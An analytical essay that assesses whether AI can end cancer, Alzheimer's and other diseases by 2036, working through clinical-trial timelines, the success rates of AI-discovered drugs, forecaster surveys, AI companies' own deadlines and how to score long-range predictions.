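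Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target and design the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. This took about 18 months instead of the usual 4 to 5 years, according to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*. The first trial in people began in 2021. Insilico registered a Phase 3 trial in July 2026, with an expected start at the end of August and 52 weeks of treatment for each patient, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026). If enrolment takes the usual 16 months and the review takes a year, approval would come around 2030. AI would then have saved about 3 years from a process that would otherwise have taken 13 or 14, making it about 1.3 times as fast.

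Amodei predicted a roughly tenfold speed-up. For a single drug, that would mean cutting 12 years to about 14 months, including the trials. His essay suggests that a drug that works very well could take about a year from start to finish, so he was counting on much shorter trials as well as faster discovery.

At the current median time from first trial to market, a drug that entered its first trial in December 2026 would reach the market in December 2036, a month too late for the prediction in the video. Some drugs move faster than the median, and those already in trials have a head start. But unless trials become much shorter, most of the treatments needed to make cancer a relic by 2036 must enter trials within the next few years.

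### More drugs instead of faster ones

Optimists can reply that delay is different from output. Trials can run side by side, so the number of new drugs each year depends on how many candidates enter trials and how many succeed:

Approvals per year = candidates entering trials per year × success rate

Raising the success rate of drug candidates from 10% to 30% would triple the number of approvals without shortening any trials. Doubling the number of candidates as well would multiply approvals by six. The IQVIA Institute counted 79 new active substances launched worldwide in 2025 and expects 70 to 80 a year for the next five years. Tripling the expected number would give about 225 a year.

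However, the extra drugs would arrive only after trials and review. If the success rate tripled for every drug entering trials from the start of 2027, and trials and review took 7 years, there would be 75 approvals a year until the end of 2033 and 225 a year after that. The total for 2027 to 2036 would be 1,200 instead of 750, or 1.6 times as many. If trials and review took 10 years, the total would still be 750, because the first extra drugs would arrive in 2037. The extra drugs could therefore transform medicine in the 2040s but do little to fulfil a prediction that ends in 2036.

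The success rate also has to rise in the right phase. Here is what different improvements would do:

| Scenario | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 and review | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry averages | 50% | 34% | 52% | 9% |
| Better Phase 1 only | 85% | 34% | 52% | 15% |
| Better Phase 1, slightly better Phase 2 | 85% | 40% | 52% | 18% |
| Better in every phase | 85% | 60% | 60% | 31% |

Even if every drug passed Phase 1, the number of approvals would only double. Reaching 30% would require far fewer failures in Phase 2, where most drugs fail.

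The last scenario would also need three times as many large (Phase 3) trials, because 51 of every 100 drugs that enter Phase 1 would go on to Phase 3, compared with 17 under the industry averages. Companies would have to pay for these trials and find patients for them at a time when enrolment is already slowing. The problem would be smaller if the new drugs worked so well that each trial needed fewer patients.

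The same thing could happen earlier, in the laboratory. If AI proposes ideas faster than researchers can test them in cells and animals, untested ideas will pile up and testing will become the bottleneck.

The number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research, after inflation, has fallen about 80-fold since 1950. Researchers call this Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards, because Moore's law describes the steady improvement of computer chips. OpenAI points out that the decline continued while one method of making new molecules became 800 times more productive and DNA sequencing improved a billionfold. A forecaster who starts from this base rate should therefore doubt that faster discovery will be enough. Amodei would answer that those tools sped up single steps, whereas powerful AI would do nearly everything a biologist does, including choosing which experiments to run.

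The number of approvals is also a poor measure of progress toward cures. Amodei notes that the average cancer drug extends life by only a few months. Tripling the number of such drugs would help patients but would not cut cancer deaths by 95%.

### Do AI-discovered drugs succeed more often?

The first large analysis, by Jayatunga and colleagues in 2024, found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered molecules (88%) had succeeded in Phase 1, as *Redefining drug discovery* reports. The historical range is 40% to 65%. In Phase 2 the success rate was about 40%, based on only about ten completed trials. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* compares this with a current industry average of 29%.

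The Phase 1 result is unlikely to be luck. If the true success rate were 65%, the top of the historical range, 21 or more successes out of 24 would happen only about 1% of the time. The Phase 2 result could easily be luck, because a true rate of 29% would produce four or more successes out of ten about a third of the time.

There are other possible problems besides chance. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* warns that much of the data came from the companies themselves, and that they defined "AI-discovered" differently. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, Bender and colleagues also object that most of these programmes worked on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

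Newer figures show the same pattern. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports a Phase 1 success rate of 75% for AI-enabled drugs at small companies over the latest three years, well above that of similar companies that did not use AI. In Phase 2 the two groups did about equally well, and too few drugs had finished Phase 3 to compare. This is still a real gain, because if AI were only pushing weak drugs through Phase 1, the AI-enabled drugs should have failed more often in Phase 2. But the sample was small, and success rates for the industry as a whole had not changed.

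*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a likely explanation. Phase 1 mostly tests whether the molecule is safe and how the body absorbs it and breaks it down. Phase 2 tests the biological idea that acting on the chosen target helps patients. AI seems to have become good at designing molecules, but there is little sign yet that it picks better targets. Amodei's prediction depends on better ideas about biology, so the Phase 1 results are weak evidence for it.

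### Which drugs are furthest along?

Haque, Sai-Palm and colleagues presented *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, a count of AI-enabled treatments that had entered human trials, at the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology. According to IntuitionLabs, they found 117 such treatments from 63 companies by December 1, 2025. Of these, 60 had completed Phase 1 and 8 had completed Phase 2. A treatment can complete a phase without succeeding in it, so these are not success rates. Other trackers use their own definitions, and one counts more than 173 programmes. The FDA doesn't record whether a company used AI to discover a drug, so there is no official total.

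Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026) reported in July that no AI-discovered drug had yet won FDA approval. These are the leading candidates:

| Drug | Company | Disease | Latest stage | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Takeda | Psoriasis | FDA decision due in early 2027 | Known |
| GB-0895 | Generate:Biomedicines | Severe asthma | Phase 3, about 1,600 patients | Known |
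| Rentosertib | Insilico Medicine | Lung scarring | Phase 3 registered, 320 patients | New |

Takeda says that about 70% of patients who took zasocitinib, a daily psoriasis pill, had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks in two Phase 3 trials. The BioSpace article *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* reports that in a third trial, zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of more than 35% of patients, over 2.5 times the rate for Sotyktu, an approved drug that acts on the same protein.

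If the FDA approves zasocitinib, headlines will probably call it the first AI-designed drug, but whether it counts depends on the definition. BioSpace describes it as designed with AI, but IntuitionLabs leaves it out of its table of selected candidates. It almost certainly fails LEAP's test, which requires AI capabilities from after 2022, because the molecule was already in trials by 2022.

Zasocitinib and GB-0895 act on proteins that approved drugs already target. They may be better medicines than their rivals, but other researchers had already shown that the biological idea works. Rentosertib is a better test of whether AI can find new ideas, but the evidence that it works is weaker. In a Phase 2 trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres over 12 weeks in the group on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group. With so few patients,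 the true average gain on that dose could plausibly have been from 11 to 186 millilitres. Only 67% of the highest-dose group finished the treatment, compared with 88% of the placebo group.

None of the three drugs treats cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease or mental illness, the four kinds of illness in Amodei's video. AI companies have many cancer drugs in trials, but most are in the early phases.

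Some AI drug candidates have failed. According to IntuitionLabs, the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials was DSP-1181, a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder. It entered trials in 2020, and its developer dropped it two years later. An eczema drug from BenevolentAI did not relieve itching or inflammation, and Schrödinger stopped work on a cancer drug after two patients died from the treatment. About ten out of eleven ordinary candidates also fail, so these cases don't show that AI is bad at finding drugs.

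Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that grew out of Google DeepMind, missed its first deadline for drug trials. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said it would have drugs in trials by the end of 2025, then moved the date to the end of 2026. By July 2026, with five months left, the company had raised $2.1 billion in its latest funding round but had not named a drug candidate.

### How Amodei thinks trials could get shorter

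Amodei did not assume that intelligence could solve everything at once. His essay lists five things that limit what it can do:

- The outside world is slow. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing, and more thinking can't replace it.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that nobody can predict them well.
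- People impose limits through laws, habits and ethical rules, including the rules for clinical trials.
- The laws of physics set limits that nothing can get around.

He expects these limits to slow AI at first, then matter less as AI finds ways around them, for example by inventing laboratory tests that replace animal experiments. Some delay would remain, because researchers have to repeat certain experiments a number of times however intelligent they are. But many projects could run at the same time. This is why he expects up to a century of progress in ten years, but not in one year.

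His argument about trials starts from the claim that they are slow largely because most drugs barely work. Detecting a small benefit takes a large trial, and regulators then have to weigh it against the side effects. A drug with a large benefit needs far fewer patients. The table shows roughly how many a trial would need in each group, by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit):

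| What the trial measures after one year | Without the new drug | With the new drug | Patients in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients still alive | 50% | 55% | 1,560 |
| Patients still alive | 50% | 90% | Fewer than 20 |
| Healthy people who develop a disease | 1% | 0.8% | 35,000 |
| Healthy people who develop a disease | 1% | 0.05% | 900 |

Amodei is therefore right that very good drugs would make trials much smaller, which would save a lot of money and most of the 16 months that companies now spend on enrolment. But every trial in the table still lasts a year, however good the drug is.

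Very small trials also miss rare side effects. Researchers need about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. Regulators may accept that uncertainty for people who would otherwise soon die, but they are less likely to accept it for an Alzheimer's prevention pill that millions of healthy people might take for decades.

His main example of a fast approval is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which took nine months. He argues that two months would have been enough. The vaccines show that regulators and companies can move quickly, but the trials also produced a clear result early because the virus was spreading so fast that many people in the placebo groups caught it within a few months. Alzheimer's develops over many years, so a trial of a drug to prevent it would take much longer to show a difference.

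In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he urges regulators to prepare for many drugs that "work really well out of the blue". In a reply quoted by the news site Transformer, Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, says that some trials have to measure whether patients survive or stay free of cancer for five years, and a better drug doesn't shorten that wait.

Both want trials to use *biomarkers*, measurements such as the level of a protein in the blood that show early whether a treatment is working. A good biomarker could shorten a five-year wait to a few months. But researchers first need data from long trials to show that it predicts how patients do later. AI could help by finding biomarkers in the records of old trials, at least for diseases where someone took the right measurements.

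The number of attempts a cure needs matters as much as the length of each one. Amodei expected that a cure might take "a few tries". Three tries of a year each would fit into a decade. But if trials and review take 7 years, a drug that enters its first trial in 2027 reaches the market in 2034, too late for researchers to learn from the full results and develop a better drug by 2036.

### Do the critics doubt the date or the cures?

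Some critics think the cures will take longer than Amodei says, and others doubt that AI can deliver them at all. A cure for most cancer in 2050 would prove the second group wrong but not the first.

Constantin reports that Karl Lauterbach, the former German health minister, said it is impossible to cure cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years. The length of clinical trials gives him a strong argument, but he doesn't need to go as far as "impossible". Taken literally, that is a forecast of 0%, which would receive an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score if the cures did arrive in time.

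Shrivastav's *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* quotes Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, as calling the tech leaders' projections "complete BS". He said that Vertex had evaluated about 50 AI companies that worked on 10,000 compounds, and that none had produced a viable drug on its own. This objection to what AI can do draws on experience, but it concerns the tools those companies had at the time, and Amodei's 2024 prediction was about much more capable AI. Requiring AI to do the work on its own is also a demanding test. Zasocitinib suggests that AI can at least help design a successful drug.

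The cardiologist Eric Topol uses AI in his own research and considers himself a "superfan" of Hassabis, according to The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets*. But in his own article, he complains that the AI leaders' promises lack specifics. He is criticizing how they make predictions, not the date or the cures.

Several biologists who spoke to Transformer think missing data will slow AI down. AlphaFold could learn to predict protein shapes because scientists had spent decades building a large, tidy collection of known shapes. No such collection exists for cancer, which is more than 200 diseases. Measuring the contents of a cell usually kills it, so researchers can't watch the same tumour cell change over time. Martin Borch Jensen of Gordian Biotechnology says AI will get stuck on questions that need data nobody can produce in bulk. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity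 company NewLimit, gives the lifespan of monkeys as an example. He also says robots still struggle with laboratory work that requires constant small decisions, which limits how much of the data collection AI could take over.

These objections mainly concern the date, since researchers can eventually collect the missing data. Amodei's essay also lists slow biology and missing data among the limits on AI, so he and these biologists disagree mostly about how quickly AI could get around those limits. Eric Kelsic, the head of Dyno Therapeutics, told Transformer that AI will not cure cancer by itself but will be a critical part of how people cure all disease.

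Another objection, which would apply even to a perfect AI, is that markets sometimes stop good drugs. Emilia Javorsky, a physician and scientist at the Future of Life Institute, makes this argument in an essay that Marcus discusses in *F Cancer*. New antibiotics are unprofitable because doctors have to use them sparingly to keep bacteria from becoming resistant. The cancer drug tanespimycin was hard to make and had little time left on its patent, so further investment was difficult to justify. Cheaper discovery and smaller trials would weaken this objection by reducing the sales a drug needs to pay for itself. They would help less with antibiotics, because doctors would still have to limit their use.

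Marcus also quotes David Ricks, chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, as saying that AI models were not particularly good at biology or chemistry because they had learned from human language. Forecasters made similar arguments about mathematics before 2026, so Ricks's argument is a weak basis for a ten-year forecast. The objections based on the length of trials have held up better, because they don't depend on how capable AI becomes.

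### What forecasters expect

In the LEAP survey that also covered the Millennium problems, the median expert expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 1.6% of sales of recently approved US drugs in 2027, 5% in 2030 and 25% in 2040. For 2040, the public's median was 15% and the superforecasters' was 45%. As a group, superforecasters gave a 25% chance that the share would be above 70%. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that this is one of the few subjects on which superforecasters were clearly more optimistic than experts.

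For 2040, the most optimistic quarter of the experts expected a share of at least 50%, and the most pessimistic quarter expected 10% or less (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Optimists pointed to the high success rates in Phase 1 and expected every drug company to use AI by then. Pessimists replied that early AI-discovered drugs had done no better than other drugs in Phase 2. Some also thought that AI might mostly produce drugs for rare diseases, which have low sales.

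The figures for 2027 and 2030 are low because trials take years. A drug that goes on sale in 2030 after 10 years of development entered its first trial in 2020. One panellist thought 2027 was too early because no AI-discovered drug appeared to have started Phase 3. GB-0895 has since started Phase 3, in December 2025, but it is unlikely to have large sales by the end of 2027.

AI-discovered drugs' share of sales could depend on a few very successful products, since a small number of drugs account for much of the industry's sales. A popular AI-discovered psoriasis pill would raise that share without bringing a cure for cancer any closer.

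A later LEAP survey, from June and July 2026, asked about health itself. Panellists gave forecasts for a world in which AI progress up to 2030 is slow and for one in which it is rapid. These are the experts' medians, from Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*:

| Measure | 2023 | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
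|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, in 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy, in 2100 | 79 | 85 | 95 |

The experts therefore expect rapid AI progress to bring large benefits, but far smaller and later ones than Amodei does. With rapid progress, they expect deaths from the three infections to fall by 80% over 27 years and life expectancy to be 95 in 2100, compared with Amodei's figure of 150.

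Many panellists doubted that AI-discovered treatments would do much to reduce deaths from the three infections in the near term, because these deaths occur mainly where health care is poor. Medicines for all three already exist. Amodei's essay also took poverty into account, so a forecast of deaths is a stricter test than the one he set himself for infectious disease.

The panel's median forecasts for the Millennium problems were far too low, and the medical forecasts may be too. But a math problem is solved once someone has found and checked a proof, so better AI was enough to make those forecasts wrong. The medical forecasts would be equally wrong only if AI found the treatments and people then tested them, paid for them and got them to patients.

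## How can a ten-year prediction be judged before its deadline?

Progress in clinical trials can provide early evidence about the medical predictions for 2036. A treatment that ends a disease by then must first get through trials, so working backward from the deadline gives the latest date for each stage. AI companies have also made shorter-term predictions, and the deadlines for some of these have already passed.

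### Working backward from 2036

Amodei's deadline falls in November 2036. If trials and review take about seven years, a treatment has to enter trials by about the end of 2029 to win approval in time. For the disease to become a relic by the deadline, trials have to start even earlier, because doctors have to prescribe the approved drug to millions of people, and it has to work. If that takes two years, which would be unusually fast, approval has to come by the end of 2034 and the first trial has to start by the end of 2027.

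The dates depend heavily on how long trials take:

| Length of trials and review | Latest start for approval by the end of 2036 | Latest start if the treatment needs two more years to spread |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | End of 2033 | End of 2031 |
| 7 years | End of 2029 | End of 2027 |
| 10 years | End of 2026 | End of 2024 |

AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) gives the FDA's typical ranges as several months for Phase 1, several months to two years for Phase 2, and one to four years for Phase 3. With a year for review and no gaps between trials, a normal programme takes about three years at the shortest. The industry's recent median is ten years. On the median schedule, the treatments that would decide the prediction would have had to enter trials two years ago.

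Amodei expects very effective drugs to need much shorter trials, so he could accept programmes that start as late as 2031. Forecasters can check this defence in 2031. If three-year programmes are going to end major diseases, at least one drug for a common chronic disease should have gone from its first patient to approval in about three years by then. If none has, a defender can no longer simply assume that the drugs needed to end those diseases will be approved that quickly.

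### Milestones for Alzheimer's disease

Alzheimer's is a convenient example because researchers count the drugs in trials every year. In 2026 they counted 158 drugs in 192 trials, up from 138 drugs in 182 trials the year before, according to BusinessWest. The number in Phase 3 rose from 31 to 36 and the number in Phase 2 from 75 to 84, using the 2025 figures in *Rethinking Alzheimer's Disease Therapy*. But the number in Phase 1, where a surge of AI-designed drugs would appear first, stayed at 45. Over the past decade, the number of drugs in trials has grown by 35%, according to the Alzheimer's Association's *Alzheimer's Disease Drug Development Pipeline is Growing in Size, Number and Variety* (2026), or about 3% a year.

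Few of these drugs are likely to succeed. *Redirecting Alzheimer's disease therapeutics* reports a 0.4% success rate for Alzheimer's drugs from 2002 to 2012, when the FDA approved only one. At that rate, the chance that at least one of the 45 drugs in Phase 1 reaches the market is about one in six. The odds have probably improved, because the FDA has since approved antibodies that slow the early stages of the disease, but none comes close to ending it.

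Alzheimer's drugs already in later trials are closer to reaching patients than newly discovered ones. According to GeneOnline, researchers in eight Phase 3 trials were due to finish collecting data on their main question in 2026. UNLV, whose researchers lead the count, says 56 of the drugs are already sold for other conditions, so their safety is known and they could reach patients sooner. If one of these drugs ended Alzheimer's, the prediction about the disease would come true, but AI might deserve little of the credit.

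Amodei gave no number for "relics", so suppose the prediction is that new US cases of Alzheimer's will be at least 95% lower in 2036 than in 2026. The milestones below follow the seven-year schedule with two years for the treatment to spread. The probabilities are invented, and each row starts from a 20% chance that the prediction will come true:

| Deadline | Milestone | Chance of meeting it if the prediction will come true | Chance if it won't | If met, 20% becomes | If missed, 20% becomes |
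|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | At least 90 drugs are in Phase 1, double the 2026 count | 40% | 10% | 50% | 14% |
| End of 2030 | A Phase 2 trial shows that a drug stops the disease from getting worse | 85% | 15% | 59% | 4% |
| End of 2033 | A Phase 3 trial shows at least 90% fewer new cases | 95% | 5% | 83% | 1% |
| End of 2034 | The FDA approves a treatment with that effect | 98% | 4% | 86% | 0.5% |

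A miss in 2030 would lower a 20% chance to about 4%. A 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4. A miss is 15% likely if the prediction will come true and 85% likely if it won't, so a miss multiplies the odds by 15/85, which makes them about 1 to 23.

Missing the 2028 milestone would be only weak evidence against the prediction, because one excellent drug would be enough to end the disease. Meeting it would also be weak evidence, since companies could do so by putting 45 weak drugs into trials. The Phase 2 result is the first milestone that should change a supporter's mind if it is missed. A supporter who expects shorter trials can choose later dates, but should choose them now rather than in 2030.

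Combining several misses as if they were independent would be a mistake. If no drug has stopped the disease in Phase 2 by 2030, the later milestones will probably be missed too, so those misses add less evidence against the prediction than the table suggests. Some disappointments should hardly count at all, such as Alzheimer's being about as common in 2032 as it is today, because on this schedule that would be true even if the programme were succeeding.

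### The companies' own deadlines

AI companies have made several predictions with earlier dates. This is how they stand on December 5, 2026:

| Prediction | Made | Due | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: AI can make very small discoveries | November 2025 | 2026 | True, but far too cautious |
| OpenAI: AI can make more significant discoveries | November 2025 | 2028 or later | True of mathematics about 16 months early |
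| OpenAI: an automated research intern | October 2025 | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| OpenAI: an automated AI researcher | October 2025 | March 2028 | Open |
| Amodei: AI is better than all humans at almost all things | January 2025 | 2026 or 2027 | Open |
| Hassabis: Isomorphic Labs has drugs in human trials | 2025 | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Hassabis: the same, with a new date | January 2026 | End of 2026 | Open, with 26 days left |

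The first two come from OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025). The company was "pretty confident" about the larger discoveries but added that it could be wrong. Ten months later, its system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and the Riemann proof followed in November.

Anyone who read the two statements together would have expected only small discoveries in 2026. Neither was strictly wrong, because an AI that makes large discoveries can also make small ones, and a system that exists in 2026 can still exist in 2028. But scorers who penalize Hassabis for drug trials that start a year late should also penalize OpenAI for being more than a year too cautious. OpenAI knew more about its models than any outsider, so its excess caution is also evidence that AI companies don't always exaggerate.

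OpenAI didn't say what counts as a discovery. If the word covers only findings about the natural world, the second prediction may still be open.

The prediction about a research intern is harder to score. Sam Altman had called an automated research intern "plausible" by September 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. On September 6, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the goal. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

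OpenAI's published figures show that its AI agents still needed human direction. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of the agents' output. The definition allows for human direction, so the goal appears to have been met as worded, but OpenAI both set the goal and judged whether it had been met.

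OpenAI's goal for March 2028 needs a clearer definition. Fortune (2026) describes a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. Altman said that OpenAI wanted to "define what that means rather than satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. OpenAI could define the goal now with measurements it already publishes. For example, it could predict that agents will complete most week-long research tasks without human intervention.

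At the World Economic Forum in Davos, Amodei predicted that AI would be "broadly better than all humans at almost all things" by the end of 2027, though he called it a guess. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Believes A.I. Could Double Human Lifespans* (Observer, 2025), which quotes the prediction, also reported that lifespans could double as soon as 2030, apparently by counting five years from the speech instead of from the arrival of powerful AI.

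A missed deadline can lead to a dispute about wording, as it did with the Isomorphic Labs prediction. Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026) reported the original prediction as AI-designed drugs in clinical trials. After the company missed its 2025 date, Hassabis told Bloomberg that he "misspoke" and had meant preclinical trials, which the company had begun, according to Quartz (2026). Preclinical work is done in cells and animals, so the prediction counts as a success under the new reading and a miss under the original one.

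The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs* says the company expects to apply for its first trial and begin testing in people by the end of 2026. On November 17, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced that it had raised $5 billion. It reported good preclinical results that were "setting the stage for clinical entry", but gave no date for a trial. Companies normally have to wait 30 days after applying to the FDA before starting a trial, so Isomorphic would have had to apply by about December 1 to begin an American trial in 2026.

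In April 2024, Stéphane Bancel, the head of the vaccine maker Moderna, said that AI would probably help scientists "understand most diseases" within three to five years, according to Semafor's *Moderna CEO says AI will help scientists understand 'most diseases'*. That puts the deadline between 2027 and 2029, about when the decisive treatments have to enter trials. The prediction would be a useful milestone if Bancel had said how to tell whether scientists understand a disease.

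So far, the predictions about work done on a computer have come true on time or early, while the one that also needed laboratory work is late. One drug company is a small sample, but the difference affects how much we can infer about medicine from the mathematical results.

### Does success in mathematics make cures more likely?

Suppose that before the Riemann proof someone gave a 30% chance that AI's ability carries over to experimental science. They thought a mathematical breakthrough was 90% likely if it does and 60% likely if it doesn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives:

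Chance of carry-over = (0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 ÷ 0.69 = 39%

The breakthrough raises the chance from 30% to 39%. The increase is modest because a breakthrough was likely either way. The 60% matters most here, and people can reasonably disagree about it:

| Chance of a mathematical breakthrough without carry-over | Chance of carry-over after the breakthrough |
|---|---|
| 20% | 66% |
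| 60% | 39% |
| 85% | 31% |

Someone who thought only a very general intelligence could prove the Riemann hypothesis should choose a low number and update a lot. If they instead thought AI would master mathematics first, because computers can check proofs, they should choose a high number and update very little.

The effect on the medical prediction is smaller still. Suppose the chance of ending Alzheimer's by 2036 is 10% if AI's ability carries over and 1% if it doesn't. The breakthrough then raises the overall chance from 3.7% to 4.5%. Even if we were certain that the ability carries over, the chance would be only 10%, because trials would still take years. If we counted the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results as separate breakthroughs, the chance that the ability carries over would rise to 49%, but we would be counting much of the same evidence twice.

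The best evidence for carry-over comes from physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in fields ranging from fluid flow to black holes. A world expert could typically solve one within about a day, but no physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 without human hints, at an average cost of under $3. The researchers had at first marked several of those 49 answers wrong, but when the experts rechecked their own solutions, they found subtle errors and confirmed that the AI had been right each time.

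One problem was to calculate when information starts to escape from a particular kind of black hole. A physicist who had co-written a paper on a similar problem in five dimensions needed about a day to adapt the calculation to four. Other experts would have needed several days. The AI had to understand a very terse question, adapt the equations and write a program to solve them, which is much closer to everyday research than a mathematics contest is.

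But the problems are also well suited to AI. Each has a definite answer that a computer can check, and most are variations on published calculations, whereas nobody has published a calculation that could be adapted to cure Alzheimer's. GPT-6 Astra solved 46 even without access to the web, so it must have memorized much of the literature.

Chandra and colleagues report that AI agents have made no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. They argue that a calculation comes late in research, after someone has built a theory and asked a good question about it. In their experience, agents propose dull problems and are poor at switching to a more promising question when they get stuck. These are impressions rather than measurements. Their test also could not have shown a breakthrough, because they had asked contributors to publish important results instead of submitting them.

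The one problem that every model failed was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. Biologists face a similar task when they try to work out the cause of a disease from its effects. But the curve problem is only one example, and part of its difficulty came from a play on words.

A correct answer can also rest on faulty reasoning, as *PHYRD* (2026) notes. This is another physics test, and it includes 43 problems that change the assumptions of a published theory and require a new derivation. Some of the models' remaining failures were missing steps in the argument, not just mistakes in algebra.

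There is also some evidence from biology, where Isomorphic Labs says its design system is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a hard test of how drug molecules fit into proteins. That should help chemists design molecules, but the system uses specialized models, so the result is little evidence of whether an AI that is good at mathematics will also be good at biology.

The main argument against expecting success in mathematics to carry over to biology is that biology has no quick way to check an answer. In mathematics, thousands of AI agents can try different approaches and quickly drop the ones that fail. An AI working on Alzheimer's would get far fewer chances to learn from its mistakes, and a result in mice may not hold in people. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the kind of intelligence that solved the Riemann hypothesis doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and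 coding, so a model could do the hardest mathematics and still struggle with ordinary tasks such as planning a wedding.

TheoPhysEval weakens the strongest version of that argument because theoretical physics is neither pure mathematics nor ordinary coding. It doesn't address the argument about checking, and Amodei himself counts slow experiments among the limits on AI.

A success in experimental biology would be much better evidence. Suppose AI picks a new target for an Alzheimer's drug and the drug succeeds in Phase 2. If this result is 50% likely with carry-over and 10% likely without it, seeing it would raise the chance of carry-over from 39% to 76%.

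### How accurate are forecasts over decades?

Milestones help to judge a prediction but not the forecaster, because hardly any forecasters have a scored record over such long periods. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* considers scoring old forecasts instead of running a new ten-year experiment. Many of these are too vague to score, and Open Philanthropy adds that the data needed to check a precise one may no longer exist, for example because a government agency has stopped collecting them.

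Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored predictions that Tetlock had collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Astral Codex Ten calls this study of 25-year forecasts, *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, the "lone bright spot". Both groups of forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or other groups would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would break away.

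On nuclear weapons, specialists did better than other well-educated forecasters, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. The specialists' score worsened only from 0.02 at 5 years to 0.05 at 25. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, so expertise didn't help, and errors grew with time about 2.5 times as fast as on nuclear weapons.

All of these scores are far better than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast gets, partly because the events were rare. Only about 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions had a yes answer within 25 years. A forecaster who knew those percentages in advance and used them for every country would have scored about 0.10 on the nuclear questions and 0.17 on the border questions. Against that demanding baseline, the specialists' skill score at 25 years was about 0.5 for nuclear weapons and 0.1 for borders.

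Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's weaknesses. It had few forecasters, only four of whom were nuclear specialists in 1988, and the forecasters spent about a minute on each country. They could choose only multiples of 10%, so 65% of their answers were zero. The researchers also chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance, and the period was fairly calm.

The study is probably a better guide to medicine than to mathematics. Building a nuclear weapon usually takes a country years, outsiders can detect some of the work, and specialists knew which countries had started. People who follow drug trials have a similar advantage because they can see which phase each treatment is in, but a mathematical proof may appear without any warning.

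The study by Tetlock and colleagues is a weaker guide to predictions that AI will achieve something unprecedented. They chose events that had happened before at a low but measurable rate, whereas nobody has cut new cases of a disease like Alzheimer's by 95% in ten years. Another of their 1997 questions, whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, is a closer match because no country had done so since 1945. Nuclear specialists gave an average chance of 11% within 25 years, and the other forecasters gave 18%. No nuclear weapon was used, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, they would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 (lower is better). A sudden cure could reverse the ranking of medical forecasters in the same way.

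Tetlock and colleagues therefore want people who disagree to state, before new evidence arrives, how likely they think a result is and how far it would change their minds. If optimists give a result a 50% chance and sceptics give it 10%, seeing that result should multiply the odds that the optimists are right by five. For the Alzheimer's milestones, one of Amodei's supporters could estimate the chance of each milestone assuming his prediction will come true, and a critic could do the same assuming it won't. They would need to publish both sets of estimates before the first milestone comes due in January 2028.

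## When is partial fulfilment acceptable?

Even if supporters and critics publish estimates for every milestone, they may disagree in 2036 about whether a partial success is good enough. Suppose the head of a company says that AI will cure ten diseases by then, and it cures three, saving many lives. If the speaker gave each cure a 90% chance, the average Brier score is 0.57, more than twice as bad as saying 50% every time. Someone who gave each cure a 30% chance scores 0.21. Three cures can do great good even if the forecast was poor, so whether they are good enough depends on what the statement was for.

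### Five purposes and their standards

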